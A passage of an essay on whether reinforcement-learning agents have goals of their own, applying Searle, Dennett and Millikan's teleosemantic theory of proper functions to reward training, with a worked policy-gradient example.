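# Intrinsic and derived goals in reward-trained AI: what teleosemantics says

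## What makes a purpose intrinsic or derived

A purpose is what something is for or what it aims at. A *derived purpose* is one that a thing has only because someone else intends or uses it that way. A hammer, for example, is for driving nails because people design and use hammers to do that. An *intrinsic purpose*, which some philosophers call original, doesn't depend on anyone else's intentions or interpretation. A heart's purpose of pumping blood seems to be intrinsic, since hearts pumped blood, and sometimes failed to, long before anyone had a view about them.

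Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces systems that are hard to classify as having intrinsic or derived purposes. People write a rule that scores a program's behaviour, and a training procedure alters the program so that its scores rise. The finished program may play chess or steer a robot, and people naturally say that it is trying to win or wants to reach the door. Whether it has goals of its own or only carries the goals of whoever wrote the scoring rule depends partly on how training works and partly on what it takes to have a purpose at all. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on functions, and a history of selection or learning usually fixes those functions. Training looks, at least at first sight, like such a history.

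"Purpose" covers both functions and goals. A *function* is what a part, trait or disposition is supposed to do, and can fail to do. A *goal* is an outcome that a whole system pursues through its actions. For example, an animal's heart has a function, while the animal itself has goals such as reaching water.

The philosopher John Searle held that no function is intrinsic, not even the heart's. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* (Kroes, 2003) sets out his reasoning. An object can have a function it never performs, as a broken screwdriver does, so a function must be more than what the object causes. Searle thought the values of conscious beings supply the rest. Hearts circulate blood whether or not anyone observes them, but they are *supposed* to do so only relative to the value we place on survival. It is hard to deny that a function is more than what an object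 causes, but Searle's conclusion also assumes that only a valuing mind could supply the "supposed to". The philosopher Ruth Millikan rejects that assumption. On her theory of proper functions, past selection supplies it.

### Original and derived intentionality

Searle drew a parallel distinction for *intentionality*, the power of minds to be about things or to represent them. Intending is only one of the many mental states that have intentionality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. A belief about icebergs also has it, while an iceberg itself isn't about anything. The notion bears on goals because a desire is about the state of affairs that would satisfy it.

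Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compares three remarks. A man who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty, that his unwatered lawn is thirsty, and that "j'ai grand soif" is French for "I am very thirsty". The man's thirst is *intrinsic* intentionality, a real state of his that involves a desire to drink. The lawn has no intentionality, but is in a condition in which the man would be thirsty. Searle calls this way of talking *as-if*, and considers it harmless as long as nobody takes it literally. The French sentence does have meaning, but its intentionality is *derived* because the meaning comes from French speakers.

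There are two ways to deny that a trained agent has goals of its own. Its goal might be real but derived, like the meaning of the sentence. Or it might have no goal, and merely behave in a way that is convenient to describe in terms of one, as with the lawn. Searle uses a reductio to argue that as-if intentionality is not real intentionality. A dropped stone moves just as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and followed a rule for getting there. Anyone who counts as-if intentionality as real must credit the stone with a desire, along with everything else that obeys physical law.

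Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, attack the other boundary, the one between derived and what they call "original" intentionality. Their example is an American soft-drink machine that detects US quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock as the quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but a US quarter now counts as a slug. What the machine's accepting state detects depends on what people have selected the machine to do. Few philosophers would dispute this about a vending machine, but they disagree about whether human minds are any different. Dennett and Haugeland compare a written shopping list with the same list in the memory of a shopper. The ink on the paper has derived intentionality, and in their view whatever stores the items in the shopper's brain has exactly the same status.

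If human goals are derived too, calling a trained agent's goals derived doesn't distinguish them from its designers' goals. But Dennett's comparison of a written shopping list with a remembered one leaves a gap in the argument. The written list needs a reader who already understands it, and whether a memory needs one too is the point in dispute. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) separates four claims in Dennett's attack on original intentionality, including that humans lack it and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. It argues that his discussion establishes none of the four for the contents of thoughts.

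### Four questions under one word

Searle stipulated that "intrinsic" meant real, as opposed to as-if or derived. Other writers have not kept to that definition. Van Moer complains that the philosophical literature has no strict definition of intrinsic intentionality and that many philosophers confuse it with original intentionality. The confusion is worse for purposes, because people use "intrinsic" to answer at least four different questions.

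Sheepdogs have an urge to herd because shepherds spent many generations breeding from the dogs that herded well. But the urge is now in the dog. The dog will circle and gather sheep, ducks or children even when no shepherd is around and nobody interprets its behavior as herding. The shepherds' intentions explain how the dog came to have the urge, but the urge no longer depends on them.

*Does it depend on an observer?* A flat rock is the reverse of the sheepdog's case. Nobody made the rock for anything, but while campers eat off it, it is a table, solely because of them. A purpose can depend on people in this way and still be real. Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) gives mass, gravitational attraction and photosynthesis as examples of features that exist independently of us. For Searle, being a screwdriver does depend on us, but as Kroes points out, he still treats whether a given object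 is a screwdriver as an objectively ascertainable fact.

Some philosophers think a purpose is a system's own when fulfilling it benefits that system, as a heart's pumping keeps its animal alive. But when a honeybee stings a mammal, the barbs stick and the bee dies, so the sting benefits the colony and not the bee. If hearts have functions independently of observers, so does the sting.

"Intrinsic" is also a common word for a goal that an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to another. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Julia Haas gives the example that drinking coffee may be worthwhile in itself, while grinding the beans is worth doing only as a step towards drinking it. But the goal of grinding the beans is as much the drinker's own as the goal of having the coffee. Winning may be a chess computer's final goal, but on the common view, which Dennett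 and Haugeland describe in order to dispute it, that goal is still artificial and derived.

For trained agents, the most important question is whether their goals depend on observers, which is easily confused with the question of where those goals came from. People's intentions clearly helped cause a trained agent's behaviour, but it takes a further argument to show that the agent's goals *consist* in somebody's intending something, in the way that a rock is a table only because someone intends to use it as one.

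Machine-learning researchers use "intrinsic" in a fifth sense. An agent with "intrinsic motivation" receives reward for novelty or curiosity, for instance for reaching situations that it predicts badly. The term echoes how psychologists describe people and animals. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace human and animal play to inner states such as curiosity. Applied to a program, the term means only that the reward depends on the agent's own learning instead of on success at a task. A programmer writes the novelty bonus just as she would write the points for winning, so an agent that is curious in this sense is no closer to having intrinsic purposes than any other.

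### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is about how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its surroundings. In the vocabulary Haas lays out, the *agent* is the learner that selects actions. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it interacts with and cannot change at will, often including parts of the agent's own body. The agent receives observations and takes actions, which affect what comes next. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network with adjustable numerical weights. As it acts, the agent also receives a *reward*, a single number, from the environment.

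Training aims at high reward over time, so an action that pays nothing now may still be the best one. The quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of all rewards after a moment *t*, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The notation follows Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one step after *t*, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the return, and one ten steps from now adds about 0.39. Because the environment and the policy may be unpredictable, the usual target is the *expected* return.

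Haas gives the example of an agent that receives a reward on reaching a wall. The places on the way to the wall give no reward, but because they lead to it, the agent learns to assign them a high expected value and to pass through them. A program can learn a long series of moves this way from a single reward at the end.

The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers, and it is not part of the agent. Amir and colleagues describe the usual set-up for chess, where the rule can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A person chose those numbers. Haas describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve. She contrasts this with animals, which have no researcher and whose source of reward is an open puzzle. Lecture slides by Sutton and Barto also put the computation of reward in the environment, because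 the agent cannot change it arbitrarily.

During training, an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy's weights so that actions that led to higher returns become more probable. The resulting weights need not contain a copy of the reward function, and developers can keep running the policy after switching the reward function off. The reward function is a tool with a derived purpose, much like the hammer, but whether the policy is one too is a separate question.

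### The reward hypothesis

The *reward hypothesis*, a well-known claim in the field, can seem to answer that question. Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines it as the claim that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal over time. A reader might infer that an agent trained to maximise reward must have goals, since having a goal amounts to no more than maximising such a signal.

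Researchers who study the reward hypothesis take it as a claim about how people can *express* goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) say it concerns any goal that a designer might conceive of, and they summarise how Bowling and colleagues made it precise. On Bowling and colleagues' account, a goal is a preference ordering over outcomes, and a reward function captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order as the preferences do. Such a reward function exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk. The fifth, temporal indifference, roughly restricts how preferences between two futures may change when one more step comes before them.

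Abel and colleagues object that these axioms exclude goals that people have. The axiom of completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they argue that some values may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Similarly, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. To write a reward function, a designer with two such values has to measure one in units of the other, so the function expresses a goal she did not have. Another axiom, independence, excludes some objectives that are sensitive to risk. Abel and colleagues do not want to abolish numerical reward, but they ask researchers to understand what it leaves out and to stay open to other languages for goals.

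The objection seems right against the hypothesis as a universal claim. Being unable to compare two options seems different from being indifferent between them. A small improvement to either option should end indifference, but adding a free coffee to the breakfast does not always help people choose. The objection has little force for chess, where wins, draws and losses are already ranked. Sutton and Barto had conceded in their slides that a single number may not be an adequate notion of a goal, though they called it "surprisingly flexible".

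Even if every goal could be expressed as a reward function, as the hypothesis claims, it would not follow that everything a reward function can describe has a goal, because a reward function can describe any system's behaviour. If Searle's falling stone earned a point for every metre it moved towards the centre of the earth, it would score as well as any stone could. More generally, any system perfectly maximises a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system in fact does and 0 for anything else. If the hypothesis were false, that would not settle whether an agent has a goal either, since the agent might have one that no single number can capture. A designer who writes her goal down flawlessly and trains an agent on it still has to find out whether the agent has that goal, a different one or none.

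Sutton himself seems to have adopted Dennett's idea that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer, according to *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay. On this view, a system has a goal when describing it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. A trained agent can easily pass this test, and perhaps a thermostat can too, but in both cases the goal depends on an observer by definition. Anyone who thinks that some goals are intrinsic has to say what else they consist in, and Millikan's answer is a history of selection.

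## Millikan's theory: how selection gives functions and meaning

Your heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived to have offspring, which inherited genes for similar hearts. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping didn't help the animals, so it doesn't help explain why there are hearts today. Millikan builds her theory on this difference. Pumping blood is a *proper function* of the heart, while thumping is a side effect. "Proper" here means "one's own", from the Latin *proprius*, rather than "correct".

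Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition. An item A has the *direct proper function* of doing F if:

1. A is a copy of an earlier item, or a copy of a copy;
2. earlier items in that line did F, partly because of the features that A has copied from them; and
3. A exists because those earlier items did F.

Hearts and instincts are copied through genes, but people also copy things when they repeat a word they have heard or model a chair on an older one.

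These conditions are too broad. Rain fills the rivers, which run to the sea, where water evaporates and forms clouds that bring more rain. Each round of rain helps to explain the next, yet rain isn't for anything. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, therefore also requires a contrast between items that had the feature and produced the effect and competitors that did neither. The line with the feature must have survived because of the effect.

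An item's function depends on what its ancestors did, so an item can have a function that it is unable to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. An item without any defect can also fail when the conditions in which its ancestors succeeded are missing, as healthy lungs do under water. Failure can even be common. Millikan, in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, points out that the colouring of many small animals has the function of hiding them from predators, although predators eat most of them. Millikan calls functions "normative" only because they set a standard from which an item can depart. She doesn't imply that a function deserves approval. A virus, for example, has parts whose function is to get it into human cells.

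Many rival accounts define a function by what a thing can do now. In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of a larger system that we want to explain. If we want to explain how soil stays moist, clouds have the function of producing rain. Millikan thinks that Cummins described something real and useful, but a cloud that gives no rain hasn't malfunctioned. Resemblance to working items doesn't explain how a broken item gets its function, because driftwood in the shape of an oar isn't an oar, and a can opener that works on an entirely new principle resembles no earlier can opener. Saying that the broken item would work in normal conditions doesn't help either, because normal conditions differ between species. Being under water is normal for a shark and fatal for a mouse, and Millikan argues that we have to look at each species' history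 to find out which conditions count as normal for it.

Millikan intends her definition of "function" to work the way "water is H₂O" does, as a claim about what the things we call functions turn out to have in common. She therefore accepts that a molecule-for-molecule double of you that came together by chance would have organs without functions, just as fool's gold isn't gold. Several philosophers have objected to theories that tie functions to evolution on the grounds that William Harvey announced what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of natural selection. This would be a good objection if Millikan were reporting what people have in mind when they say "function", but she isn't.

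### The leaking gas hose

Larry Wright had offered a simpler account in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes his 1976 version: the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. By this test, the heart's function is pumping, since pumping is a result of having a heart and hearts are there because they pump.

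Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in 1976. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it, he breathes in the escaping gas and passes out. The break lets out gas, and it is still there because it lets out gas, since otherwise he would have mended it. So by Wright's formula, the function of the break is to let out gas, which is absurd.

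Similarly, a man who grips a live electric pole can't let go because of the current flowing through him. Wright conceded in 2010 that by his original formula the grip would have the function of letting the current through. He now requires the effect to be a "virtue", which under natural selection means that it helps the organism survive and reproduce. The formula also has trouble with malfunction, because pumping isn't among the results of a heart that doesn't pump.

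Millikan's definition excludes the hose without appealing to virtues, because the break isn't a copy of earlier breaks that let out gas. The gas explains why this break has lasted, but not why a break of this kind came to exist. Millikan insists that her account and Wright's don't overlap at all. Wright thinks an organ can be there because of what it does now, and denies that this reduces to what organs like it did in the past. Millikan objects that he never explains how one present fact could cause another.

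Because functions come from past selection, it matters how far back we look. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their flippers are no longer for flying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection. Selection can continue after a trait has spread to the whole population, by weeding out new mutations that damage it. On this view, a flipper gets its function from what has recently kept flippers in existence, even if forelimbs first evolved for a different reason.

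### How new things get functions

If a function always required ancestors that had done exactly the same thing, nothing new could have one. Millikan's solution starts with a chameleon. Suppose chameleons change colour only to hide. (Real ones may also do it to signal to each other, as Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.) A mechanism in the skin rearranges the pigment. It helped past chameleons by making their skin match the background, which was sometimes green and sometimes brown. Selection therefore favoured the mechanism for matching, not for producing any one colour. Matching is a *relational proper function*, a function of producing something that bears a certain relation to something else. It is also a direct proper function, like the heart's function of pumping.

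When the chameleon sits on a brown branch, the mechanism has to turn the skin brown to match the branch, so turning the skin brown is the mechanism's *adapted proper function* while the chameleon stays there. If the chameleon moves to a green leaf, the mechanism's adapted proper function becomes turning the skin green.

The brown skin also has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism does this by making the skin brown. Millikan calls this a *derived proper function*, because the skin gets the function from the mechanism that made it brown. If the branch had a lichen pattern that no chameleon had ever sat on, the matching pattern in the skin would still have the function of hiding the chameleon, even though the pattern itself had no ancestors.

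Roloff states the conditions exactly. Let *m* be a producer, such as the pigment mechanism, and let *m\** be its product, such as the brown skin. Then *m\** has the derived proper function F₂ if and only if:

1. *m* has both F₁ and F₂ as proper functions;
2. *m* performs F₂ by first performing F₁; and
3. *m* produced *m\** in something close to the way in which its ancestors typically succeeded in performing F₁.

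Here F₁ is making the skin match and F₂ is hiding the chameleon. The second condition prevents the skin from inheriting all of the mechanism's functions. If the mechanism also helped heal wounds, that wouldn't make healing a function of the brown colour. The third condition includes the words "close to" to allow for defective products. When a sick chameleon goes blotchy on the branch, its skin still has the function of hiding it but fails to do so.

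A derived proper function is different from a derived purpose such as a hammer's, despite the similar names. The chameleon's brown skin gets its function from the mechanism that made it, not from anyone's intentions.

Learned behaviour can get functions in the same way as the brown skin does. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. The learning mechanism has the relational function of getting the pup to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a disposition to collect and eat urchins, and doing so is the derived function of that disposition. A pup whose mother eats abalone acquires a disposition with a different function. Evolution need not have selected for either diet. Millikan extends this account to learning by trial and error, by imitation and by reasoning. The things a mechanism produces can also help to produce other things. For example,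 a mechanism for forming concepts makes concepts, which then help to form beliefs. Behaviour that an animal learns by trial and error may also have a direct function, if repeating an act that worked amounts to copying it.

Selection must still have happened somewhere. When a mutation first produces a useful trait, the trait has no proper function, because it was not produced by a mechanism whose function is to produce such traits. It gets a proper function only after its effects have helped produce more copies of it.

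### Tools and their makers

On Millikan's theory, every artefact made for a purpose has that purpose as one of its proper functions. If an inventor builds a device to open cans, her intention has the function of getting cans open by means of the device, so the device inherits the function of opening cans. It has this function even if it is the first of its kind and never opens a can. Intentions can also confer very specific functions. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of someone who intends to use a screwdriver to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood. Driving that screw into that piece of wood is then also a derived proper function of the screwdriver.

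Artefacts can also get functions by being copied. People kept making screwdrivers because earlier ones turned screws, so turning screws is a direct function of each new one. The makers don't have to understand why the original worked. If a boatbuilder copies the hull of a boat that always came home, the feature that kept that boat steady has the function of keeping the new one steady, even if the builder doesn't know which feature it was.

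An artefact may get different functions from its maker's intentions and from the things it was copied from. If a factory copies an ordinary screwdriver but intends the copies for prising open paint tins, each copy has the functions of turning screws and opening tins. Such functions can conflict, as Millikan discusses for words, which she treats as artefacts of a kind. English speakers go on using statements partly because hearers have often gained true beliefs from them, so producing true beliefs is a proper function of statements. Someone who lies intends a statement to produce a false belief, so the statement has that function too and cannot fulfil both.

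For Millikan, intentions have purposes in the same sense as hearts, and in a 2004 book she wrote that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological and intentional purposes. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes this. It grants that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful *only because* of those functions. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations of how something works now from ultimate explanations of why it evolved. On this view, an agent's intentions are purposeful in the proximate way and the brain mechanisms in the ultimate way. The fact that intentions have functions doesn't entail that functions are what make them purposeful. Millikan would have to support the stronger claim by how much it explains, as one supports the claim that water is H₂O.

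### Whether derived functions are needed

The philosopher Justin Garson accepts that derived functions can work but considers them an inelegant addition. He says Millikan first denies direct functions to anything that isn't a copy, then gives such things functions of a lesser rank. He and David Papineau prefer to say that an item can get a function by outlasting its rivals, without being copied. For instance, connections between nerve cells may compete in a growing brain, and the ones that survive would get functions directly. Mihnea Capraru has a related complaint, that Millikan defines two different things and calls them both proper functions.

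Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions add nothing to the direct ones. Saying that the pigment mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin brown means only that it has the function of matching and that the branch is brown. This rests on Millikan's principle that one should describe a function in the most general terms that explain how the thing works. Her example comes from Elliott Sober. If fruit flies evolve thicker skins under heat, the skins are for insulation and not only for keeping heat out, because they would work the same way against cold. Likewise, the chameleon's mechanism is for matching, and "turning brown" describes the result on a particular branch.

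This seems right about adapted functions. Derived functions require a further step, because the brown skin is a different thing from the mechanism that made it. But if the mechanism hides the chameleon by turning its skin brown, it is hard to deny that the brown skin is for hiding it. Roloff also points out that Garson and Papineau's theory would not remove the need for the distinction. If outlasting rivals confers functions, some of those functions will be relational, so there will be adapted and derived ones too.

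Garson and Papineau argue that Millikan's theory still misses some functions, such as those that arise when animals learn to seek drugs. When an action leads to something good for an animal, its brain normally releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind the action. Alcohol, nicotine and amphetamines trigger dopamine release without the benefit, so the connections behind taking the drug also grow stronger. Garson and Papineau say that these connections have the function of getting the animal to seek the drug, but that this cannot be a derived function because the learning system is not operating in its normal way.

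Roloff answers that a product doesn't need a perfectly normal origin to have a derived function. False beliefs, for example, are still beliefs, even though belief-forming mechanisms produce them in less than ideal circumstances. In the drug case, the dopamine strengthens the connections as usual, and only the cause of its release is unusual. This is a good reason to think that the connections have derived functions, but it doesn't show which ones. If they inherit the learning system's ultimate function, they are supposed to secure things that benefit the animal, and they fail whenever the animal takes the drug, whereas on Garson and Papineau's account they succeed whenever it takes the drug. Roloff claims to have shown only that this account doesn't make derived functions dispensable, not that it is wrong.

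### From functions to meaning

A stomach has the function of digesting food, but it doesn't represent food. For Millikan, representation requires a *producer* that makes a sign, a *consumer* that uses it, and a systematic correspondence between different signs and different states of affairs. Evolution or learning must have fitted the producer and consumer to each other so that they do a job together.

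Beavers slap the water with their tails when they detect danger, and other beavers that hear the slap take cover. The slapping beaver is the producer, and the consumers are the beavers that hear it, or more exactly the mechanisms inside them that respond. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain why the slap represents danger. The consumers' function is to get the beavers out of danger. They did this in the past by responding to slaps that came when there was danger, so they can succeed in their normal way only if danger is present. The slap represents that condition, so a slap at a harmless floating log is false.

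"Normal" refers to how the consumers did their job when they succeeded, which may have been less than half the time. A slap could still represent danger even if most slaps were false alarms, as long as the true alarms saved enough beavers to keep the practice going.

The beavers also needed oxygen to escape, but the slap doesn't represent oxygen. Ryder and colleagues explain this with a *mapping rule*, which pairs each possible sign with a possible state of affairs. The time and place of a slap correspond to the time and place of the danger, but nothing about a slap varies with the oxygen in the air.

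Honeybee dances have a richer mapping. A bee that has found nectar dances on the comb. In a typical species, the angle of the dance from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar as seen from the hive, so a dance 40 degrees to the right of vertical corresponds to nectar 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The same rule covers a dance at 41 degrees, even if no bee in that hive has ever danced at that angle. That dance has a derived proper function, which is to send the watching bees in the corresponding direction.

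The producer and the consumer can be parts of the same animal. For example, a frog's visual system produces a state that its prey-catching system consumes, though philosophers dispute whether that state represents food, flies or small dark moving things.

### Descriptive and directive representations

The slap and the dance are *descriptive* because they correspond to how things are. A representation can also be *directive*, meaning that its function is to bring about what it represents. Desires and commands are directive. If a door is shut and I believe it is open, my belief is wrong and I should change it. But if I want the shut door to be open, there may be nothing wrong with my desire, and I have to open the door to satisfy it.

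A descriptive representation may help its consumers do many things, and its content is the condition under which it helps them in the normal way. The content of a directive representation is instead what it has the function of causing. For example, a state of the motor cortex may have the function of getting the muscles to put an arm in a certain position, with different states corresponding to different positions. A state can therefore direct an arm into a position that no ancestor's arm was ever in.

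Beaver slaps and bee dances are directive as well as descriptive. The dance corresponds to where the nectar is, and it also has the function of sending the watching bees there. Millikan calls such signs *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. Human minds usually divide the two roles between beliefs, which describe, and desires, which direct. To go to the fridge for a beer, a person needs both the belief that there is beer in it and the desire for one.

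On Millikan's theory, the content of a desire is the state of affairs that the desire has the function of bringing about. It is supposed to do this by guiding its consumers, which are the systems that plan and carry out actions. The desire has this content even if it fails to perform its function. Someone who wants to climb Everest and never leaves home still has a desire whose function is to get her to the top.

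Desires also have effects beyond the ones they are for. A desire to eat may lead to eating, then to survival and then to children, and each step may be a function of the desire. But wanting to eat doesn't amount to wanting children, and the mapping rule helps explain why. The difference between a desire for soup and a desire for bread corresponds to the difference between eating soup and eating bread, but not to any difference in survival, since both desires help keep the eater alive. Millikan says that a purpose is explicitly represented only where other representations in the same system could have represented other purposes instead.

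In Papineau's simpler theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which past selection favoured that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty with the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Presumably nobody has ever wanted this, so when someone first does, the desire has no history of selection and, on the simplest form of Papineau's theory, no content. Millikan can say that the mechanisms that form desires have the relational function of producing states that guide action towards whatever those states map onto. The new desire then gets a derived function from those mechanisms, as a bee's new dance does from the mechanism that produces it. This assumes that our desires belong to a system with a rule that extends to new cases, which seems reasonable for desires that people build out of concepts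 they already have.

Millikan's theory has more difficulty when what benefits a creature differs from what it seems to want. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, some of which have a mutation that gives them an inner state when they see red. They enjoy it so much that each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks that the kimu want to see red and may have no idea that snorf exist. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents that there are fewer snorf this way, because that had to be true for the kimu to benefit. But if somebody plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run to it. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill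 than seeing red. That may be so, but seeing red better explains why the kimu run to the flag. A theory that ties content to past benefit can attribute a goal to a creature that poorly predicts what it will do in new conditions.

Not every function of a behaviour is a goal of the animal. The blink reflex has the function of keeping sand out of the eye, but no state in the reflex stands for a sand-free eye rather than some other outcome. Selection can produce behaviour that reliably leads to a result without producing a directive representation of that result. So evidence that a trained agent was selected for reaching the door wouldn't be enough to show that the agent represents reaching the door as its goal. One would also need to find states inside the agent that map onto different outcomes, and a consumer that those states guide towards those outcomes.

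### The objection of Hutto and Myin

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can give an inner state the function of guiding an animal's responses to its surroundings, but deny that this makes the state true or false. In their view, the simplest minds are directed at things in the world without representing them, and content arises only with social practices. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) divides their objection into two demands on any theory of content. Representations must be capable of being true or false, and they must represent a thing *as* being a certain way, so that a mind can represent one object in two different ways.

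The first demand is a serious problem for theories that define content as a correlation plus a function. The rings of a tree correlate with its age, but they can't misrepresent it. A mechanism whose function was to correlate with age in the same way might fail to do so, but critics say this failure still wouldn't misrepresent the age. Mann and Pain agree that this may count against some versions of teleosemantics. But in Millikan's version, the mapping is the correspondence a sign must have for its consumer to succeed in the normal way, not a correlation that already existed. A sign that lacks this correspondence is false, and its falsity explains why the consumer failed.

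Mann and Pain's reply also covers signs that are true by accident. A bee's dance mechanism might misfire and by luck produce a dance that points to nectar. The watching bees would find the nectar, and the dance would be true even though the nectar didn't cause it. A theory that defines a sign's content as whatever normally causes the sign has trouble explaining this success. Mann and Pain ask what more anyone could want from truth conditions, and complain that most critics never say. They suspect the dispute might even be verbal, since Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about how the mechanisms work and what they are for.

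John Haugeland did try to say what was missing. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds' detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although the striped butterflies are good to eat. Haugeland argued that we have no biological grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes stripes for yellow, since responding to stripes is part of how a normal detector works. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland's own standard of objectivity, which involves an agent's commitments about how objects behave, might rest on functions too. Millikan's emphasis on consumers also suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding a butterfly helped the birds only when it was poisonous, so the detector's state represents poison rather than yellow, and every bird in the species is wrong about every striped butterfly.

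Mann and Pain don't try to meet the second demand. They argue that a theory of content can do without guises, and that Millikan can explain the cases that seem to require them another way. This matters for desires as much as for beliefs. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and didn't want to marry his mother, though Jocasta was his mother. Whatever brings about a marriage to Jocasta brings about a marriage to his mother, so the function of his desire can't distinguish the two. We could say instead that he had two concepts of the same woman and hadn't connected them. His desire would then be to marry her, however we describe her. But to predict what he would do on learning who she was, we would need to know which concept his desire involved as well as what the desire was for.

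## Whether training by reward works as selection, and when it yields goals

Suppose a robot comes to a fork, where going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns nothing. Its policy has a single adjustable weight, θ (theta), which fixes the probability of going right:

$$\pi(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

When θ is 0, the odds are even. After each move, the training algorithm changes the weight by this rule:

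$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

This is a *policy-gradient* update. The action the robot has just taken is *a*, and *R* is the reward it received. The learning rate α (alpha), here 1, sets the size of the steps. The last term, ∇ log π(*a*), gives the direction and rate at which a change in θ would make that action more likely. For going right, it is 1 − π(right).

If the robot goes right on its first move, the rule adds 1 × 1 × 0.5 to θ, and the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If it goes right again, the rule adds 0.38, which brings θ to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. A move to the left would have changed nothing, because the reward would have been 0.

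Training has retained and strengthened the robot's disposition to go right because going right led to the reward. The robot's wheels may also have scuffed the floor each time it turned right, but the scuffing didn't help produce the reward. So we can distinguish what going right is for from what it merely happens to do, just as we can say that a heart is for pumping blood and merely happens to thump.

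The rewards matter only insofar as they differ. Let *p* be the probability of going right. With probability *p* the robot goes right and θ rises by α(1 − *p*)*R*<sub>right</sub>. Otherwise it goes left and θ falls by α*pR*<sub>left</sub>. The average change per move is therefore

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{left}})$$

If both directions give a reward of 1, the average change is zero. The weight still moves after each reward, so the robot may end up going right most of the time by luck. Biologists call this kind of change in a population *drift* and distinguish it from selection. The average change is also zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because a robot that always goes the same way never gets the reward for going the other way. Natural selection likewise needs variants that differ in how well they reproduce.

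### One system and directed changes

The robot's training differs from natural selection in two obvious ways. Natural selection works on a population of organisms, but there is only one robot. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they would help, whereas the update changes θ to make the rewarded action more likely.

These differences needn't affect the path that training takes. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single neural network whose weights undergo small random mutations. After each mutation, a rule accepts or rejects the new weights depending on the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network performs. The paper proves that this procedure amounts to gradient descent with some noise added, although gradient descent calculates each weight change from the slope of the loss instead of mutating weights at random. The proof doesn't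 require a population of networks.

But on Millikan's account, a thing's function depends on why it exists, and two histories can lead to the same weights for different reasons. If a random mutation survives because it lowered the loss, the new weights have already done something useful, whereas gradient descent calculates an improvement and changes the weights before the new ones have done anything.

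In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare weights that reduce a network's errors, and so tend to survive training, with traits that increase an animal's fitness. They say the crucial disanalogy is that changes to the weights are directed, but deny that this is relevant to teleosemantics. In both cases, they argue, optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

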